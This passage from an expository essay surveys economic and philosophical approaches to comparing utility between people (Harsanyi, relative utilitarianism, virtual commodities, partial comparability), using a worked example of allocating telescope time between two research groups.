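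Akbarpour and colleagues find two reasons to sell below the market price or give goods away. One is that a low willingness to pay is a strong sign of need, as in the example. This is most likely for expensive essentials. The other is that a label identifies a group whose average weight exceeds the value of revenue, but the designer cannot pay cash to that group alone. If everybody in the group would pay something for even the worst version of the good, the designer should offer that version free to those with the lowest willingness to pay. Markets remain best in many cases, perhaps most. When a government allocates a resource to companies, it can usually do more good with the revenue than by subsidising the companies, and for everyday goods willingness to pay mostly reflects taste.

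The model takes the weights as given. Data can show that people who would pay only £1 tend to be poor, but someone still has to decide that a pound in their hands counts five times as much.

Macías, whose own proposal for voting is an early karma mechanism, defends money in a note on the Effective Altruism Forum. Macías calls money a "universal Karma token" and argues that a simple auction does better than a karma mechanism unless there is a clear argument for forbidding people to trade the tokens for money. Macías thinks there is such an argument for voting. If a voter would gain £10,000 from a result but has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, the vote is worth a penny to that voter. A rich person could buy 100,000 votes for £1,000, and the price would be almost no guide to how much people care about the result.

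This puts the burden of proof in a reasonable place, though "better" involves an unstated comparison between people. An auction for places in a priority lane makes every driver better off than karma would only if the proceeds compensate those who are outbid. Otherwise, the auction favours drivers to whom a pound matters less, the kind of case where Akbarpour and colleagues would depart from the market. Karma ignores how urgent a driver's journeys are in general, while money bids reflect both that urgency and the driver's wealth. Which error is worse depends on how unequal the drivers are.

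### Reported satisfaction

Governments also use a scale that doesn't use prices. Almost 90 per cent of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, treat the answers as comparable across people. They admit that comparability is "surely not perfect" but argue that the answers would not correlate with people's circumstances and behaviour as they do without a good deal of it.

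They then asked 2,068 people in the UK how much it matters to raise somebody's score by one point, with a rise from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median answer for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. This roughly matches a rule that adds up the square roots of people's scores, which gives some priority to the worse off. One in five respondents said the questions made no sense to them, and their answers showed no such priority, so the true median may favour the worse off more. The survey measures how the public would weigh points on the scale, but the results depend on the assumption that a score of 2 means the same for everyone. Correlations with income or illness support that assumption only on average, which is enough to compare large groups but much less useful for comparing two research teams.

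### Choices under risk

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum of utilities from people's attitudes to risk. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a modern statement with three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does society.
- If nobody prefers lottery q to lottery p, society ranks p at least as high as q, and strictly higher if somebody prefers p.
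- For each person there are two lotteries that this person ranks differently and everybody else finds equally good.

Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, and every weight is positive.

If each person has the same expected utility under two lotteries, society must be indifferent between them, so society's utility depends only on individual utilities. When a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two, and by the first assumption the same holds for society. With other odds, the averages are weighted by those odds. Society's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve all such averages.

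The theorem does not determine the weights, so any efficient schedule in Case II is still best for some choice of weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, add that the weights may depend on people's preferences. A planner could give almost no weight to someone with supposedly bad taste, or extra weight to someone with unusual preferences, and still satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions.

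Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the deeper objection that the numbers in the sum may not measure welfare at all. Suppose one schedule gives A and B expected utilities of (4, 4) and another gives them (1, 9). With equal weights, society prefers the second, by 10 to 8. But the square roots of these numbers represent each agent's ranking of lotteries equally well, because a higher number always has a higher square root. If the square roots are the true measure of welfare, the schedules yield (2, 2) and (1, 3), which have the same total. People's choices can't show which measure is right, because someone who turns down a gamble may see little extra good in the big prize or may dislike risk.

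Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that there was no precise quantity called well-being for Harsanyi to get wrong. The early utilitarians talked about adding up happiness without settling whether one gain was exactly twice another. Choices under risk are one way to settle this, and on this view the objection is "a semantic storm in a teacup". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a different defence, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark grants that this defence identifies a feature of expected utility that the objection ignored, but does not accept that it vindicates Harsanyi.

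Greaves's reply seems strong for comparing one person's gains with each other. But the telescope's principal needs to know how A's unit of utility relates to B's, which Greaves treats as a separate question that the reply was not meant to answer.

### Giving everybody the same range

Relative utilitarianism puts different agents' utilities on one scale by stipulating that everyone's utilities range from 0 to 1. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries.

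Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. They measure how strongly a person prefers one schedule to another as a difference in the probability of getting that person's best outcome. In Case III, schedule P gives B the rounds worth 5 and A all the others, which yields 1.5 for A and 1.25 for B. Always winning is worth 2 to each agent, so to A schedule P is as good as a 75 per cent chance of getting every round. Schedule Q also gives B the rounds in which neither value is high. It yields 1.125 for A and 1.625 for B, so to A it is as good as a 56.25 per cent chance. Moving from P to Q therefore lowers A's equivalent chance by 18.75 percentage points and raises B's by the same amount. The new condition, called impartiality, requires society to be indifferent when two people's interests conflict with equal strength and nobody else is affected. Society must then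 be indifferent between P and Q, so the agents' weights on this scale must be equal.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that people's preferences don't imply that strength must be measured this way. Their scale treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't, and they cite Robbins's remark that this is an ethical assumption.

Other units are just as easy to calculate. One can divide each agent's values by its highest value, so that every agent's best round counts the same. One can also divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically are from their average, so that every agent's values have the same spread. In each case the item goes to the agent with the higher adjusted value, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows the results for Case III, where A's values are 1 and 3 and B's are 1 and 5.

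| Unit (A's, B's) | A's adjusted values | B's adjusted values | Utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always winning (2, 2) | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.5 or 2.5 | (1.3125, 1.4375) |
| Highest value (3, 5) | 0.33 or 1 | 0.2 or 1 | (1.6875, 0.9375) |
| Standard deviation (1, 1.73) | 1 or 3 | 0.58 or 2.89 | (1.875, 0.625) |

With the first unit, B wins whenever its value is 5, and the agents share the rounds in which both values are low. With the second, A wins every round in which both values are low, and a coin toss decides when both are high. With the third, A's 3 counts for slightly more than B's 5, so B wins only when its value is high and A's is low. All three allocations are Pareto efficient and stay the same if we multiply B's values by ten, and each treats the agents alike in some respect. Yet B's utility with the first unit is more than twice its utility with the third. The Nash solution gives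 each agent a utility of 1.375, which is close to the first allocation.

Dividing by the standard deviation also oddly favors agents whose values vary little. Suppose agent C values a round at 1.9 or 2.1, each with probability ½. The standard deviation is 0.1, so C's adjusted values are 19 and 21, and C beats A in every round. An agent who valued every round equally would have a standard deviation of zero, so its adjusted values would be undefined.

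These rules violate independence. Schedule R gives B the rounds worth 5 only when A's value is low, and yields utilities of (1.875, 0.625). B gets no low-value rounds under either P or R, so raising B's low value from 1 to 3 would leave both agents' utilities under these schedules the same but change B's unit.

| Unit | Adjusted totals (P, R) if B's low value is 1 | Adjusted totals (P, R) if B's low value is 3 |
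|---|---|---|
| Always winning | 1.375 and 1.25: P ranks higher | 1.107 and 1.116: R ranks higher |
| Standard deviation | 2.22 and 2.24: R ranks higher | 2.94 and 2.60: P ranks higher |

If B values ordinary rounds more, both rankings reverse, in opposite directions. B's best rounds become a smaller part of what it could hope for, so they count for less with the first unit. B's values also vary less, so a given difference between them counts for more with the second. Using the highest value as the unit causes the same trouble, because the ranking of schedules that give B only low-value rounds would then depend on how good B's best rounds are.

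Dhillon and Mertens accept the violation. They assume that we can only tell whether one person's preference is stronger than another's from how both people rank other alternatives, so they drop the part of independence that stops society from responding to the intensity of preferences. Börgers and Choo keep a milder condition, which lets society ignore an alternative only if everybody regards it as equivalent to some lottery over the others.

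Someone must still choose the list of alternatives. Suppose it includes closing both research groups, with the same losses as in the Nash example, 100 units for A and 1,000 for B. A's utilities then span 102 units and B's span 1,002. After rescaling, A's low value exceeds B's high value, so an option that nobody wants causes A to get the telescope in every round. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called relative utilitarianism "extremely unsatisfactory" for this sort of reason.

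Their remedy is to measure each person's range over the Pareto-efficient outcomes only. Closing both groups is not efficient, so it no longer affects the units, which go back to 2 and 2 in Case III. They show that only one measure of inefficiency satisfies their six axioms, the average loss per person in these units compared with the best total. By this measure, the loss from a coin toss in every round is 0.125 in Cases I and II and 0.1875 in Case III. Gonczarowski and Segev apply the measure to random serial dictatorship, in which people choose objects one after another in random order. No mechanism that uses only people's rankings and rewards honesty can reduce the worst-case loss by more than 28 per cent. Adding a new efficient outcome can still change people's ranges and so their weights.

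Computer scientists often normalise for a more practical reason. Without normalising, they could prove little about mechanisms without money. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, points out that such results have a meaning that requires no common scale. In Case III, the coin toss achieves 73 per cent of the highest total when we divide each agent's utility by its utility from always winning, so no allocation can raise both agents' utilities by more than 37.5 per cent, whatever units we use. This is useful, but as with Csóka's factor for the auction, no efficient allocation falls short by this measure.

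### A common unit without a common good

Caradonna and Raines (August 2026) try to supply the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa found missing. They begin with the case in which everybody's utility is linear in some good. That good can serve as a yardstick because the operation "add t units of it" raises everybody's utility by t and can be described without mentioning anybody's preferences. Other operations can also provide a yardstick.

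They define a virtual commodity as a family of operations on social outcomes, one for each amount t. Adding nothing must leave an outcome unchanged, and adding one amount and then another must have the same effect as adding both at once. Extra apples qualify, as does multiplying everybody's consumption by a constant, where adding t units means multiplying by e^t.

A virtual commodity can measure someone's preferences if that person always prefers more of it, and if adding the same amount to two outcomes never reverses the person's ranking of them. Caradonna and Raines prove that the person then has a utility function, unique apart from an added constant, that rises by t whenever we add t units of the commodity. Conversely, every utility function that is smooth enough has at least one such commodity as its unit, so choosing a unit for a person's utility means choosing a virtual commodity.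 Caradonna and Raines call a list of utility functions interpersonally comparable if a single virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

Some lists of utility functions are not comparable. Suppose Ann and Ben share one pot of tea or coffee and have identical preferences, but Ann's utility is always ten times Ben's. Any operation that adds 1 to Ben's utility adds 10 to Ann's, so they have no common unit. More generally, leaving aside some irregular cases, a list is comparable exactly when, at every outcome, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate.

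Caradonna and Raines prove that, on comparable lists, a planner who satisfies strict Pareto, anonymity and independence and uses only comparisons of gains must maximise the unweighted sum of utilities. This is the familiar result for unit comparability, but their proof cannot assume unrestricted domain because the planner considers only comparable lists. The virtual commodity identifies the unit, so the planner no longer has to assume that the numbers share one.

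They then look at people who rank lotteries over money prizes by expected utility, and find that three well-known rules are all sums of comparable utilities in different units:

- Harsanyi's weighted sum results if one unit moves a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others, in any direction that everybody likes. The direction determines the weights.
- Relative utilitarianism results if one unit moves probability from the lowest prize to the highest.
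- Nash welfare results if one unit scales up everybody's chances in proportion, away from the lowest prize. It multiplies everyone's gain over the worst outcome by the same factor, so the comparable utilities are logarithms of gains, and their sum ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does.

If there are enough people with sufficiently varied preferences, the only other possibilities are mixtures of the first and third kinds, such as the Nash product with a benchmark worse than the lowest prize.

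In the telescope example, the choice of unit changes which allocation maximises the sum of utilities. Suppose that in Case II the telescope is idle some of the time. One possible unit gives each agent one extra round in a hundred, chosen at random from the idle ones. This raises A's utility by 0.02 and B's by 0.20. If we count these gains as equal, B's numbers are inflated tenfold, and the corrected sum is largest when the agents' high and low values are treated alike, as in Case I. Another unit gives A ten extra rounds in a thousand and B only one. Each agent's utility then rises by 0.02, so the numbers need no correction, and the sum is largest when B gets every round. Both units are equally objective, since one can apply them without knowing anybody's preferences.

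Caradonna and Raines's test cannot choose between them either. It rules out some lists when people's preferences concern the same thing, like Ann and Ben's shared pot. But each research group cares only about its own rounds, so whatever numbers we start with, some change always raises both at the same rate. The list would still pass if we squared A's utilities and left B's alone. The same is true for any number of agents who care only about their own share.

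### Two tax reforms

The test has more force for households that choose among the same goods. Caradonna and Raines consider three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2, which spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income on the first of two goods. Both goods cost 1. Reform A raises the price of the first good, reform B raises the price of the second, and both reforms bring in the same revenue.

Economists often add up money-metric utilities. A household's money-metric utility is the income it would need, at some fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. The second table row uses reference prices of 2 for the first good and 1 for the second.

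| Measure of welfare | Total loss from reform A | Total loss from reform B | Better reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit: a proportional increase in consumption | 0.65 | 0.88 | A |
| Sum of money-metric utilities | 1.55 | 1.31 | B |

With the common unit, a 10 per cent loss of consumption counts the same for a rich household as for a poor one. The richest household spends most on the first good, so counting its losses in money makes reform A look worse.

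Caradonna and Raines object to the money-metric sum because its three numbers have no common unit. In this example, when the households start from equal bundles, small changes a, b and c in the first, second and third households' numbers always satisfy 6a − 9b + 4c = 0. No change can therefore raise all three numbers at a rate of 1, since 6 − 9 + 4 is 1, not 0. The ranking also depends on the reference prices. If the current prices were the reference, every household's loss would equal the extra tax it pays, and the two reforms would tie.

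This is a good argument against adding money-metric utilities as if they measured welfare in a common unit. It is a weaker argument for reform A, which still depends on accepting that a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to a household with an income of 2 as to one with an income of 1. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among several valid units requires further economic or normative considerations, and they do not claim that their utilities measure what people feel. Their theory replaces the question "How many of B's units equal one of A's?" with "Which change would benefit A and B equally?" The second question is easier to discuss because it concerns a definite change, such as an extra night of observing, but it can't be answered from preferences either.

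### Learning the scale from the planner

Even if the agents' choices can't reveal how their units compare, the planner's choices may reveal how the planner compares them. Under Harsanyi's sum, however, those choices are ambiguous. A planner who always gives up ten of B's units for one of A's may think A's unit is worth ten of B's, or may think the units are equal and favour A. *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Mononen, 2025) shows that this ambiguity nearly always disappears when the planner also cares about inequality.

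Suppose the planner considers one of A's units equal to ten of B's, and gives the worse-off agent three times as much weight. When A is worse off, the planner will give up as many as 30 of B's units for one of A's. When B is worse off, the planner will give up only 3⅓. An observer who sees this rate jump wherever B's utility is ten times A's can infer that the planner regards the agents as equally well off there. The observer can then attribute the factor of ten to the scale and the factor of three to the planner's concern for the worse off.

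Mononen's general rule uses a set of possible weightings of people's utilities and values each outcome by its lowest weighted average. The weighted sum is the special case with only one weighting. The utility scales and the weights can both be identified if every transfer from one person to another would change welfare in some situation. A mixture of the average utility and the lowest utility meets this condition if the lowest utility has positive weight.

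Such a planner deliberately breaks Harsanyi's first assumption. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society should prefer tossing a coin for a prize to simply giving it to one of two equally deserving people, although under expected utility the two options are equally good if either person's winning would be equally good. Mononen's planner prefers the coin toss. But the observer learns only the planner's opinion. If the planner has wrongly concluded that B exaggerates, the jump will appear in the wrong place and the method's result will contain the same error.

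Principals can also disagree about these comparisons. One member of the telescope's board might think that one of A's units is worth 4 of B's, while another thinks it is worth 25. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studies how to combine such opinions. If the comparisons are on a ratio scale, mild conditions lead to a Cobb–Douglas formula, which raises each opinion to a fixed power and multiplies the results. With equal powers, the combined figure is the square root of 4 × 25, or 10. The formula gives the same answer whether the board counts B's units per unit of A's or the reverse, whereas an ordinary average gives 14.5 the first way and, after converting back, about 6.9 the second.

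Roberts finds that if the comparisons cover only levels and gains, as they do under Mononen's method, the same conditions require the board to adopt one member's comparisons and ignore everyone else's.

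## How much comparison is enough to choose between two allocations?

One board member thinks one of A's units is worth 4 of B's, and another thinks it is worth 25. They can still agree on most of the allocation in Case II, where A's values are 1 and 3 and B's are 10 and 30. If one agent has a high value and the other a low one, both members would give the round to the agent with the high value. They disagree only when both agents have high values or both have low ones, in which case the first member would give the round to B and the second to A.

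### Partial comparability

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that earlier writers had treated people's welfare either as fully comparable, like the economist Alfred Marshall, or as not comparable at all, like Robbins. But people often make judgements that need some comparability without needing full comparability. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of the emperor Nero. We can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to match everyone's utilities exactly.

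In the theory Roberts describes, we start with utility functions whose units we provisionally treat as equal, and multiply each person's utilities by a factor of their own. Any factors are allowed as long as no one's factor is less than b times anyone else's, where b is between 0 and 1. If b is 1, all the factors are equal, and we have ordinary unit comparability. As b approaches 0, the comparisons between people disappear. One outcome ranks above another only if its total utility is higher for every allowed choice of factors, and other pairs are left unranked.

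Suppose Nero gained 100 units of utility from the fire and each of 500,000 other Romans lost 1. Even if one of Nero's units might be worth as much as 1,000 of anyone else's, his gain counts for at most 100,000, so the fire was a loss overall. Robbins's visitor, who credited his own caste with ten times the satisfaction of others, could agree even if Nero belonged to that caste.

Raising b only removes possible factors, so society keeps its ranking of every pair of outcomes it has already ranked and ranks some new pairs. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) also derives a nested sequence of incomplete rankings, using a procedure that gives people more say in a choice the more strongly they feel about it relative to some norm.

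### How precise must the exchange rate be?

In Case II, let one unit of B's utility count as r units of A's, so B's welfare weight is r if A's is 1. The board members' estimates of 4 and 25 then correspond to r = 1/4 and r = 1/25. The table shows which rule gives the highest total.

| Value of r | Best rule | Utilities (A, B) | Total in A's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/30 | A always | (2, 0) | 2 |
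| 1/30 to 1/10 | High beats low, A wins ties | (1.75, 7.5) | 1.75 + 7.5r |
| 1/10 to 3/10 | High beats low, B wins ties | (0.75, 17.5) | 0.75 + 17.5r |
| Above 3/10 | B always | (0, 20) | 20r |

The best rule changes when one of B's values becomes worth as much as one of A's. At r = 3/10, for example, B's low value of 10 is worth 3 of A's units, the same as A's high value. At r = 1/10, the agents' low values are worth the same, and so are their high values, so it doesn't matter who wins ties. Breaking ties by coin toss, which yields (1.25, 12.5), is then as good as the two middle rules in the table.

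A principal who knows only that r is between 1/8 and 1/4 can therefore choose (0.75, 17.5). A principal who takes the agents' numbers at face value, so that r = 1, should give B every round even if the true r is up to three times larger or smaller.

The choice is hardest when the principal thinks the agents have about equal stakes, so that r is close to 1/10. If there is any doubt about whether r is above or below 1/10, the principal can't say who should win ties. But a high value should still beat a low one, even if r could be almost three times higher or lower. Tossing a coin for ties is a reasonable compromise, since its total is always halfway between the totals of the two rules that always give ties to the same agent.

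Case II is easy because each agent has only two values and the agents' values have the same ratio. In Case III, where B's value is 1 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼, the best rule changes at r = 1/5, 3/5, 1 and 3. The three units we considered for this case (always winning, the highest value and the standard deviation) correspond to r = 1, 0.6 and 0.58, and they led to different allocations. A principal who can't decide among them can choose schedule P, which gives B every round B values at 5 and gives A all the others. P has the highest total or ties for it at r = 1 and r = 0.6, and falls short by less than 1 per cent at r = 0.58.

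If values vary smoothly, even a small change in r can alter the best rule, so only an exact value of r would determine the rule completely. A rough range for r would still rule out many allocations.

### Meaningless or merely unavailable?

Roberts distinguishes two reasons why a principal may be unable to compare utilities. The comparison may be meaningless, with no truth about how A's unit relates to B's, or it may be meaningful but require information the principal lacks. If the comparison is meaningless, the invariance conditions apply, and the principal must treat Case I and Case II alike. If the principal only lacks information, they may try to estimate it.

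A cautious utilitarian would rank two outcomes only if the missing information couldn't change which has the higher total utility. If we know only how each person ranks the outcomes, this leaves just the Pareto criterion. Roberts describes the more radical approach of estimating the sizes of people's gains from their rankings. If we have no reason to think any step in a person's ranking is bigger than another, we can treat all the steps as equal. Adding up these estimates gives the Borda count, so we can see it as a utilitarian's best guess from very limited information.

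The guess can depend on options that nobody would choose. The two agents in Case II rank the four rules in the table and the coin toss for ties in opposite orders, so the Borda count gives each of these five rules 4 points. If the principal adds a coin toss in every round, which yields (1, 10), the rule that tosses a coin only for ties gets 6 points, the other four get 5 and the new option gets 4. The principal could make any of the three middle rules win by adding a slightly worse version of it to the list.

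Roberts also suggests using other facts about people, such as their income or health. This conflicts with unrestricted domain, because if we can infer something about someone's welfare from their income, then not every assignment of utilities to outcomes is possible. A principal who estimates a research group's stakes from the number of people in it also has to give up unrestricted domain.

Roberts proposes representing partial comparability with probabilities. The principal could then choose the outcome with the highest expected total, or rank two outcomes only if one is very likely to have the higher total. He thinks the second approach has merit but needs more work.

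The first approach can give different answers depending on whose units are used. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1/20 or 1/5, and the principal is considering whether B should win ties instead of A. A would lose 1 unit and B would gain 10. In A's units, B's gain is worth either 0.5 or 2, an average of 1.25, so the change looks good. In B's units, A's loss is worth either 20 or 5, an average of 12.5, so the change looks bad. Averaging the board members' opinions caused the same problem. The second approach avoids this problem because whether the total rises for a given r doesn't depend on the unit. Here the total is as likely to fall as to rise, so the principal would leave the two rules unranked.

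### Knowing only the order of gains

We might know whose gain or loss is larger but not by how much. As we saw, Roberts proves that if a society comparing two outcomes for two people can use only this ranking of their gains and losses, it must add up their utilities with equal weights.

The proof starts from the fact that any such rule would also be permitted under unit comparability, so it must be a weighted sum. Suppose three people have positive weights and person 1's weight is no larger than the others'. A change benefits person 1 and harms persons 2 and 3, and person 1's gain is larger than either loss. If the gain is large enough relative to the losses, the weighted sum rises. If the gain and the losses are almost equal, the sum falls, because the other two weights together exceed person 1's. The order of the gains and losses is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the order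 can't match the weighted sum.

Unequal weights cause the same problem with two people. Suppose person 1 has a weight of 1 and person 2 a weight of 2, and person 2 loses 2 units. The weighted sum falls if person 1 gains 3 units and rises if person 1 gains 5, though person 1's gain is larger than person 2's loss in both cases. With equal weights, the larger change always determines whether the sum rises or falls. Giving weight to only one person would make that person a dictator.

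With three agents, rough bounds on the relative worth of their units can be much more useful than an exact ranking of them. Suppose A gains 10 units, B loses 2 and C loses 3. The total rises as long as nobody's unit is worth at least twice as much as anybody else's. If B loses 6 and C loses 5 instead, the total falls when the units are worth the same, but to be sure that it falls we need to know that no unit is worth at least 10 per cent more than another. How much comparison is enough depends on how close the decision is. Sen thought that rather limited comparability would often be adequate, and this is plausible for lopsided choices like Nero's.

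### Approximate comparisons

Pivato (2010) argues in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that people can make at least crude comparisons. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, we may be unable to say who is better off. Pivato thinks crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

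Pivato also argues from comparisons within one life. People remember whether they enjoyed playing the piano more as teenagers than they do now, and they choose between futures in which they would have different tastes, for instance when they decide whether to get an education. If someone can compare these versions of themselves, Pivato thinks it plausible that they can compare themselves with at least some other people. This makes it harder to dismiss all comparisons between minds as meaningless. But memories connect people only to their own past selves, so the argument helps little with people who are very different from us.

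Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, applies the idea to gains and losses. We can sometimes, but not always, say that one person would gain more from one change than another person would from a different change. Society prefers one policy to another if the first produces a larger total gain under every utility function that agrees with the comparisons we can make. Pivato proves that under certain conditions, any ranking of policies that treats people alike, respects unanimous gains and is consistent in how it combines changes must agree with this preference. The main condition is that for any change in one person's life, there is a change in anyone else's that would matter exactly as much. Pivato calls this condition somewhat restrictive. For example, it fails if there is a limit to how well off people can be, because someone near the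 limit can't gain as much as someone far below it.

In Pivato's example, Juan has $128 and Sue has $2,047. The government takes $1,023 from Sue, but $638 is lost to waste and other costs, so Juan receives only $385. Suppose that every doubling of wealth benefits a given person equally, and that we can compare benefits between people only to within a factor of 2. Sue loses slightly less than one doubling, and Juan gains slightly more than two, since he ends up with $513. His gain is therefore larger than her loss even if a doubling matters twice as much to Sue, so society should approve the transfer.

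This result depends heavily on the assumption about doubling. If each person's benefit were proportional to the money, Juan's gain of $385 couldn't outweigh Sue's loss of $1,023 on any approximate comparison of this kind. And if we could compare benefits only to within a factor of 4, the same tax would fail the test even if Juan received all of it, because he would gain only about 3.2 doublings.

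Sometimes people agree on how to compare utilities but disagree about how much inequality matters. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, study this kind of disagreement and rank one outcome above another only when every welfare function in a given set ranks it higher. For example, (3, 9) beats (5, 5) whether we add the utilities (12 to 10), multiply them (27 to 25), or add their square roots. People who disagree about which of these three rules is right can all choose (3, 9), but a supporter of maximin would choose (5, 5).

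### Comparing the order of one's own gains

Gerasimou (2026), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, uses less information than a utility scale would provide. Each agent ranks the items and the improvements from one item to another, by answering questions such as "Do you prefer a to b more than you prefer c to d?" An example with three football fans and one ticket to each of three matches shows how this approach differs from adding up values.

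| | Fan 1 | Fan 2 | Fan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match 1 | $2,000 | $100 | $20 |
| Match 2 | $1,500 | $40 | $30 |
| Match 3 | $800 | $20 | $50 |

Fan 3 should get match 3, which the others like least. Fans 1 and 2 both prefer match 1 to match 2, by $500 and $60, so the sum of values is higher if fan 1 gets match 1, while the Borda count is tied. Moving from match 2 to match 1 is the smallest of fan 1's three possible improvements but the second largest of fan 2's, so Gerasimou treats fan 2's preference as more intense and gives match 1 to fan 2.

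The method assumes that the same position in two people's lists means the same strength of preference. Gerasimou defends this on the grounds that everyone ranks the same improvements without ties, so the lists have the same length. If the lists contain all the relevant information, treating them differently seems hard to justify.

This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't measure who has more at stake overall. Multiplying all of fan 1's values by ten would not change the result. But the result can depend on an item that neither fan gets. If match 3 were worth $1,200 to fan 1 instead of $800, moving from match 2 to match 1 would be the second-largest improvement for both fans, and there would be no reason to favour fan 2. The method also can't help with a single round of telescope time, because each agent has only one possible improvement, from not having the telescope to having it.

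With three agents and three items, at least one efficient allocation is always unbeaten in these comparisons. With four or more there may be none, because the comparisons can form a cycle, as majorities do in Condorcet's example. Gerasimou's simulations suggest that this is very rare. He also gives an algorithm that starts with the usual lottery, in which people choose in random order, and then looks for swaps that give a contested item to whoever ranks the improvement higher. The lottery gives people no reason to lie about their favourites, but the new algorithm can reward them for lying about the intensity of their preferences. For example, Fan 1 could prevent a swap by claiming that the step from match 2 to match 1 matters more than the step from match 3 to match 2.

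### What could justify the bounds?

Partial comparability replaces an exact exchange rate with a range, but someone still has to justify the range. Caradonna and Raines cite Fleurbaey and Hammond's 2004 complaint that social choice theory in general takes interpersonal comparisons as given and fails to explain how to interpret them. Pivato makes a similar point about the work that followed Sen's, which assumes some system of approximate comparisons and addresses only how to use it.

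Sen replies to Robbins that comparisons need not be about mental states. People who live in lasting poverty may learn to want only what they can get, so their satisfaction can make them seem better off than they are. Observers can also compare living conditions, spending patterns and answers to questionnaires. Sen admits that each of these is easy to criticize, and suggests relying on the comparisons on which different points of view agree. He also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own.

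This kind of evidence is more useful for comparing a destitute person with a comfortable one than for comparing two research groups. For the groups, the principal could instead try several common units of the kind Caradonna and Raines propose. The two units we tried for Case II gave A one or ten extra rounds for every extra round B got, and they imply r = 1/10 and r = 1. For any r between these values, letting B win ties is at least as good as letting A win them. The range doesn't settle whether B should also win the rounds in which A's value is high and B's is low.

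But one could equally define a unit that gives B a hundred extra rounds for every one that A gets. This implies r = 1/1,000, so A should get the telescope in every round. Caradonna and Raines's test also allows this unit, and the principal can exclude it only by judging that one of A's rounds isn't worth a hundred of B's. Like an exact exchange rate, that judgement goes beyond the agents' preferences, but it is much easier to defend.
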